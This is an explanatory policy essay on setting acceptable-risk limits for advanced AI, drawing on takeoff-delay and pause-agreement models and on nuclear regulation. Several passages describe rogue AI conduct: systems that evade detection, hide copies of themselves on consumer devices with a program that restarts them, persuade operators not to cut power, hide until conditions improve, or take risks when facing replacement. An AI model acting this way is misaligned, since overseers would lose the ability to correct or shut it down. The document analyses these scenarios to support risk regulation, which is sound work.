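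How well safety knowledge carries over to stronger models matters at least as much. If half of that knowledge is lost during the takeoff, Gan's 12-month policy needs research to be 1.07 times as productive as assumed, so the policy fails in the main scenario. Gan's equations are therefore more useful than the 8 percent figure. A government can use them to identify what it would have to measure, above all how much a month of safety research reduces the danger and how long the benefit lasts.

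### How long rivals can pause together

A government can delay for longer if its rival also stops. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on an AI Futures Project plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China would pause frontier development together from 2035 to 2040. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks how long two rivals would keep such an agreement.

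The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent. A joint 12-month pause, with safety research continuing, lowers the risk to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends as soon as one country completes its takeoff. If the other country's takeoff continues and stays dangerous, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent rather than 7 percent.

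Even if both countries comply, the agreement becomes harder to sustain over time, because they keep accumulating chips. A follower that secretly resumed research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring it takes to deter it. Eventually the monitoring costs more than at least one of the countries gains from the agreement.

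| Assumptions | How long the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months, the end of the period the model covers |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |

In the main example, the agreement lasts less than a third of the planned 60-month pause. Limits on new chips would probably make it last longer, since it lasts only 10.9 months if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six.

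These dates are even less certain than the results for a single country. Gan chose the values that governments place on survival and strategic control, and says no evidence guides the choice. If governments judged the risks to be as high as those in the takeoff model, the agreement would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused even if others cheated, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone.

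The companion paper also weakens the case for a monthly ceiling in only one country. If the follower keeps racing, a ceiling on the leader raises the worldwide risk from 80 to 97 percent. The leader slows down mostly near the end, when its models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to bring less well protected models to a similar level. The risk from the leader's companies falls from 75 to 65 percent, so a regulator who looked only at them would conclude that the policy had worked.

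### A danger with no end date

Gan's main scenario includes no danger after the takeoff. In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built a model with no such end point. The model tracks the work AI systems do to build later AI systems. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct the next generation, while uncooperative work makes that generation harder to oversee, so each kind of work tends to lead to more of the same.

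Some cooperative work also produces uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Developers and cooperative AI systems find and fix some of the uncooperative systems, but the growth of AI creates new kinds of failure that existing checks miss, and uncooperative systems learn to avoid detection. The model starts with 5 percent of AI work being uncooperative, and under EleutherAI's central assumptions this share settles at about 25 percent.

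EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk, but says it chose that line "somewhat arbitrarily". Any one of these changes would bring the share below it:

- AI systems produce uncooperative work by accident about half as often as assumed.
- Uncooperative work reproduces itself at least 30 percent less effectively than cooperative work.
- Developers put about three times as much effort into monitoring, relative to the total effort on AI development.
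- Developers fix known problems about six times as fast. Fixing alone cannot push the share much below 8 percent, however fast it is, because developers have to notice a problem before they can fix it.

Under slightly more pessimistic assumptions, uncooperative work takes over completely. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain values at random, 35 percent of the simulated futures ended well.

The central result depends most on the assumption that all misbehaviour by AI systems passes itself on to their successors. EleutherAI says this assumption is false today but expects it to become more accurate. If only a tenth of misbehaviour passes itself on, the uncooperative share ends at about 1.5 percent. The model is also least reliable above the 10 percent line, because it leaves out open conflict between the two kinds of work and any emergency response by developers. The 25 percent figure is therefore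 more useful as evidence that present safety efforts could prove too small than as a forecast of where the share will settle.

The 25 percent figure is the share of AI work that is uncooperative, not the probability of catastrophe, so it isn't comparable with Gan's 8 or 75 percent. A society might survive with a quarter of its AI work uncooperative, or it might lose control at a much lower share if that work involved critical systems.

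The two models also differ on what delay achieves. In Gan's main scenario, safety knowledge never loses its value, so a year of research at the beginning reduces risk from then on. In EleutherAI's model, lowering the initial uncooperative share has no effect on where it settles. That model measures time by the growth of AI work, not in months, so slowing AI growth and safety work equally only stretches the same path over more years. Delay helps if safety work continues at its old pace while AI grows more slowly. EleutherAI considers an extreme case in which 90 percent of the effort to reproduce cooperative AI produces uncooperative AI instead. Keeping the uncooperative share near 10 percent would then require safety work to become about 30 times as productive relative to AI growth. A tenfold slowdown would provide a factor of 10, and spending ten times as much on safety would provide another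 factor of about 3 if returns rise with the square root of spending.

EleutherAI's model has no single moment when people either keep or lose control. On the central path, the uncooperative share passes 10 percent about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much as humans to AI development, and 20 percent more than five years after that point. A risk limit that lasted only until the end of an 18-month takeoff could expire while the share was still rising.

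A government that does not know whether the danger will end could limit the total risk during the takeoff, then set a much lower yearly limit that tightens over time. For example, it might allow a total risk of 8 percent during the takeoff, followed by a hazard of 0.1 percent a year that halves every decade. The hazard after the takeoff would raise the risk over all future time only from 8 to about 9.3 percent. If the hazard stayed at 0.1 percent a year instead, the total risk would pass 16 percent within a century.

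## How resilience changes the risk that can be accepted

Limits on acceptable risk usually concern catastrophes, but regulators and AI companies mostly observe incidents. The escalation probability connects the two. If f incidents happen each year and each has a probability v of becoming a catastrophe, there are on average f × v catastrophes a year. A society that accepts at most F catastrophes a year therefore has to keep incidents within

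f ≤ F / v

Suppose F, the highest risk of catastrophe that society will accept, is 1 in 10,000 a year. If one incident in ten becomes a catastrophe, society can accept one incident every 1,000 years on average. If better resilience reduces that share to one in a hundred, society can accept one incident every 100 years with the same risk of catastrophe.

Similar reasoning applies to more serious failures. Suppose an AI agent breaks into 10 hospitals and 100 patients die. If hospitals become resilient enough that each break-in causes a tenth as many deaths, an agent that breaks into 100 hospitals also causes 100 deaths, so both incidents count equally against a limit on deaths.

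Koessler and colleagues propose setting capability thresholds with risk models. These models trace the path from risk factors to harm, so they could include this link between resilience and acceptable incidents. US nuclear regulators quantify a similar link for reactors. The application to rogue AI and the additions to the formula below are inferences from their practice.

### The nuclear precedent

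If a reactor overheats and its fuel melts, the containment building should keep the radioactive material inside. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidelines in Regulatory Guide 1.174, core damage should happen less often than about once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large early release less often than about once in 100,000. "Early" means before emergency services have had time to protect people nearby.

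A plant exactly at both guidelines has a v of 0.1, because one core-damage accident in ten leads to a large early release. In SECY-90-016, a policy paper, NRC staff proposed the same figure for containment itself, so that the probability of containment failing once core damage begins should not exceed about 0.1.

Both guidelines remain in use. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman, describes a draft rule that would cap a plant's total risk at the same two figures when operators make certain changes.

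The guide also covers shut-down reactors with no working containment. For these, v is about 1, and operators may use a stricter core-damage guideline of about 1 in 100,000, which matches F/v.

But the NRC does not relax the core-damage guideline for plants with unusually good containment. They still have to meet both guidelines:

| Chance that core damage leads to a large early release | Core-damage limit from F/v | Limit under both guidelines |
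|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 per year |

The precedent therefore supports stricter limits on incidents where resilience is poor much more strongly than it supports looser limits where resilience is good. The NRC also calls its figures indicative and asks operators to keep a reasonable balance between preventing accidents and limiting their effects.

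### Incidents that no resilience can stop

Some incidents would become catastrophes whatever people had prepared, such as those in Gruetzemacher's category where regaining control is impossible. If they happen at a rate of q a year, they use up part of F, and the limit on all other incidents becomes

f ≤ (F − q) / v

The table shows how many other incidents per year this allows if F is 0.0001.

| Unstoppable incidents per year (q) | Limit if v is 0.1 | Limit if v is 0.01 |
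|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| 0.00009 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, a tenfold improvement in v raises the limit from one incident in 2,000 years to one in 200. In the last row, q equals F, so no other incident can be accepted, however much v improves.

How large q can be depends on the limit society sets for F. If F is Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year for killing everyone, nobody could show that q is below it, so resilience cannot justify accepting any incidents. Jones's break-even condition allows a much larger q, because it accepts an extinction risk of up to 1.7 percent a year.

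AI agents already cause incidents much more often than the table allows. If there were 20 incidents a year, as in the earlier invented example, and q were 0.00005, v would have to be 1 in 400,000. Showing this with 95 percent confidence from experience alone would take about 1.2 million incidents without a catastrophe. We would also be unlikely to learn q from the record, since only about one incident in 400,000 would be unstoppable.

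Physical fallbacks, such as Gruetzemacher's manual shutdown for power plants, reduce q instead of v by making some incidents stoppable. Reducing q matters most when q is close to F. With a q of 0.00009 and a v of 0.1, halving v raises the limit from 0.0001 to 0.0002 incidents a year. Halving q instead raises it to 0.00055, though this limit also counts the incidents that people can now stop.

### Does only the final harm matter?

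The formula assumes that society wants to limit catastrophes but doesn't mind how many incidents occur as long as that limit is met. Nuclear regulators have not taken that view. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island badly damaged a reactor core, but it released less than a millionth as much radioactive iodine as Chernobyl did in 1986. Judged only by the release, the plant's defences had worked. Yet the accident led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write its safety goals.

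*Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000) recommended adding a goal that severe core damage should not happen at any US plant. Travers, then the NRC's executive director for operations, noted that at most plants, a fundamental goal of 1 in 10,000 for core damage could be stricter than the NRC's limits on deaths required. He recommended keeping that figure as a secondary objective, alongside one for large early releases, to balance prevention and mitigation.

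Similar reasons support limiting AI incidents directly. Many do damage without becoming catastrophes, and each one is a sign that developers don't fully control their systems, so q may be higher than assumed. A regulator could set a separate cap on incidents, I, and require f to stay below both I and (F − q)/v. Better resilience would then raise the permitted number of incidents only until that number reached I.

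### Measuring v before a disaster

The formula is of little use if nobody knows v, and even nuclear accidents provide little evidence about it. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) compares the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which damaged five reactor cores in total. It counts only Chernobyl as a large early release. Fukushima's release was also large, but the evacuation began about nine hours before the release.

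One case in five gives an estimate of 20 percent for v, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 72 percent. F/v would vary by a factor of about 140 across that range. Even this interval assumes that the three Fukushima reactors are independent cases and that Chernobyl is comparable with other plants. Siu and colleagues reject the comparison with US reactors. The NRC therefore relies on models of individual plants, based on their design and operation.

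Nobody has a comparable design for a whole society. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes assessing a society's resilience to advanced AI by looking at the capacities and resources that help it cope with shocks. Analysts would choose what to measure by working out how a shock might unfold. The results could show whether a country is getting better prepared, but analysts couldn't convert a score into a probability because there have been no AI catastrophes to compare it against.

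Evidence from familiar dangers may not apply to new ones. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warns that some nuclear rules are based on experience with one type of reactor and may not be sufficient for new designs. Similarly, a good record against storms and ordinary cyberattacks would not show that a society could contain a rogue AI.

A cautious regulator could use upper bounds for v and q in the formula. If assessors thought v was between 0.01 and 0.1, they would use 0.1. Exercises that lowered the upper bound to 0.01 would raise the limit tenfold, which would give developers a reason to pay for good tests. It would also give them a reason to produce low estimates, a problem Koessler and colleagues raise for risk thresholds in general, so someone independent would have to run the exercises.

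### Defences that fail together

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) gives an equation for AI agents that resembles F/v. It multiplies the frequency of a threat by measures of how easily the threat could succeed and how much damage it would do, then divides by K, the factor by which safety controls reduce the probability of a catastrophic failure. For a fixed level of risk, the permitted frequency therefore rises in proportion to K.

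In their simulation of a warehouse robot with corrupted sensor data, controls cut the chance of a catastrophic failure (such as a collision) within 0.75 seconds from about 77 percent to about 51 percent. K is therefore about 1.5, meaning there could be about one and a half times as many initiating failures at the same level of risk. The researchers intend their scores for comparison, not as estimates of absolute loss.

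They also warn that the effects of several controls multiply only if the controls are roughly independent. Suppose three controls each stop 90 percent of incidents. If they are independent, v is 0.001, and with an F of 0.0001 and no unstoppable incidents, society can accept 0.1 incidents a year. Now suppose that in one incident in 20 a single cause disables all three, perhaps because they depend on the same cloud provider. Then v is about 0.051 and the limit falls to about 0.002 incidents a year, roughly 50 times lower.

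The NRC's guide addresses this problem by favouring diversity, such as using equipment from different manufacturers for the same job. Power companies, hospitals and emergency services could likewise avoid relying on the same AI model or network. But the guide says complete independence may be impossible, because some accidents threaten several barriers at once.

Incidents can also affect each other. If doubling the number of incidents overstretches the response teams and doubles v, the number of catastrophes quadruples. A regulator that allows more incidents because v is low could therefore cause v to rise.

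### An adversary that looks for weak points

An average v is suitable for accidents that strike at random. Suppose an incident could affect any one of ten power grids, and the chance that it becomes a catastrophe is 0.1 percent for nine of them and 10 percent for the tenth. If every grid is equally likely to be affected, v is about 1.1 percent. But if an AI system deliberately attacks the weakest grid, v is 10 percent, which makes the limit on incidents about nine times stricter. Strengthening the other nine grids would not change that limit.

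Gruetzemacher's physical fallbacks offer some protection even against a very capable AI, because disconnecting the power would stop it however clever it is. But the examples assume that systems now considered secure would withstand a superintelligence. An AI could also try to persuade the people in charge not to disconnect the power, a risk that Gruetzemacher says would need further measures.

An adversary may also learn from a failed attempt. In one of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, a rogue AI hides copies of itself on consumer devices before responders contain it. A small program monitors the news and restarts the AI once the restrictions end. The next incident would have a higher v than the first, because the AI would know how people had responded.

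On the other hand, resilience might lower f through the deterrent effect that Gruetzemacher suggests. But Gruetzemacher also notes that a system about to be replaced might take large risks. Deterrence could also lead a patient system to hide until it had a better chance, so fewer incidents would not necessarily mean less danger. Nobody has measured a deterrent effect on AI systems, so a regulator should not count on one when setting a limit.

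### Risk compensation

People who feel better protected sometimes take more risks, for example by driving faster in a safer car. This is called risk compensation. An AI developer might respond to better public defences by releasing systems earlier or supervising them less, until the total risk was as high as before.

The total could even end up higher, because (F − q)/v treats q as fixed. Suppose F is 0.0001, q is 0.00005 and v falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The number of incidents allowed by the formula then rises tenfold, from 0.0005 to 0.005 a year. But the extra incidents would probably come from more AI systems, or more capable ones, so unstoppable incidents would increase too. If they also rose tenfold, q alone would be 0.0005, five times the limit F.

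If there are always u unstoppable incidents for every stoppable one, the limit becomes

f ≤ F / (v + u)

Here u is 0.1, so the limit is about 0.0009 incidents a year. A tenfold improvement in v therefore less than doubles the acceptable number of incidents. Even perfect resilience to stoppable incidents would raise the limit only to 0.001 a year.

The NRC's draft rule would restrict this kind of drift at nuclear plants. It would allow a change only if it raises the frequency of core damage by less than 5 in 10 million a year and the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000 a year. Without the limit on the total, 200 changes could together add about as much risk as that limit allows. An AI regulator could similarly limit both the increase from each new model and the total for all models in use.

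Risk compensation can also be unfair. If hospitals pay for backup systems and a regulator then allows developers to cause more incidents, the hospitals have in effect subsidised the developers.

### Should resilience ever license more risk?

The opposing view is that resilience should lower total risk and never justify more incidents. Bengio and colleagues describe resilience as an additional layer of defence that keeps society from depending too much on any single safeguard. A developer that causes more incidents because society can absorb them makes society more dependent on that layer.

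This matters when an estimate of v is wrong. Leaving unstoppable incidents aside, a society with 0.0005 incidents a year and an estimated v of 0.1 has the same estimated risk of catastrophe as one with 0.005 incidents a year and an estimated v of 0.01. If the defences turn out not to work at all, the first society suffers a catastrophe about every 2,000 years and the second about every 200.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) also defines adaptation in a way that fits the opposing view, as reducing the expected harm while holding fixed which AI capabilities exist and how they spread. Adaptation in this sense makes a given level of AI capability safer, and allowing more capable AI is a separate decision.

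Bernardi and colleagues note that limits on capabilities prevent beneficial uses along with harmful ones, and become less practical as advanced AI gets cheaper to develop. If more people can build dangerous systems, incidents may increase whatever regulators permit. Society would then need more resilience just to keep the risk where it was, so an increase in resilience does not by itself justify letting developers add to the risk.

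Nuclear power shows how easily the two can be confused. Travers reports that a representative of the advocacy group Public Citizen feared in 1999 that the NRC would use revised safety goals to relax its rules. The NRC has since relaxed some rules based on risk calculations, including those on combustible gas after an accident and on ageing reactor vessels. According to Siu and colleagues, the calculations showed that the gas rules would not help in the most important scenarios, and that vessels were much less likely to crack than people had thought. Neither change allowed more accidents in return for better emergency planning.

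The NRC's draft rule suggests another basis for leniency, which is how little harm a plant could do if its safety equipment failed. The lower the radiation dose people could receive in that case, the less study the rule would require of earthquakes, floods and other hazards at the site. Small reactors could qualify for lighter requirements because they contain a smaller amount of radioactive material, without counting any help from emergency services. An AI regulator could similarly ask less of systems that could not cause a catastrophe even if every safeguard failed.

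The case against accepting extra incidents is strongest for existential catastrophes, because nobody could correct a mistaken estimate of v afterwards. It is weaker for accidents that people can recover from and whose escalation can be tested. If a circuit breaker has repeatedly stopped runaway trading agents in realistic trials, an exchange could reasonably let those agents operate with fewer manual checks. Those trials would not justify relaxing the safeguards on a system that can copy itself to other computers.

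### Whether defences arrive in time

Only defences that already work should count towards accepting more risk, because new ones can take years to build. After Three Mile Island, the NRC did not adopt its safety goals until 1986, and its rule requiring plants to withstand a complete loss of AC power came in 1988. By contrast, METR's early 2026 study expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

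The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. Society can use this time to strengthen its defences. Restrictions on access can compete with adaptation for money and attention, but they can also support it by making the buffer longer.

Suppose F is 0.0001, q is 0.00005, v is 0.01 and a regulator allows the full 0.005 incidents a year. A new capability then appears that will raise v to 0.1 once it is widely available. If the buffer lasts six months and new defences take three years, society is exposed for two and a half years. The expected rate of catastrophe over that period is 0.00055 a year, so society takes on almost 14 years' worth of permitted risk. To stay within the limit, the regulator would have to cut permitted incidents to 0.0005 a year when the buffer ended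 and keep them there until the defences worked.

AI can also speed up defences. Bernardi and colleagues, for example, recommend AI-enhanced cyber defence. Software fixes can spread much faster than people can build power stations or stock food stores, but someone still has to install the fixes, and a hospital may not be able to interrupt its work to do so.

Adaptation buffers are less useful against rogue AI than against misuse. A criminal usually has to wait until a capability is available outside the leading companies, but a rogue AI could be the first system to have it and could escape before being released. Society would then have no buffer unless it had prepared for the capability in advance. For the first system with a given capability, v therefore depends on the defences in place when the developer starts running the system internally, and a regulator would have to assess those defences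 before then.
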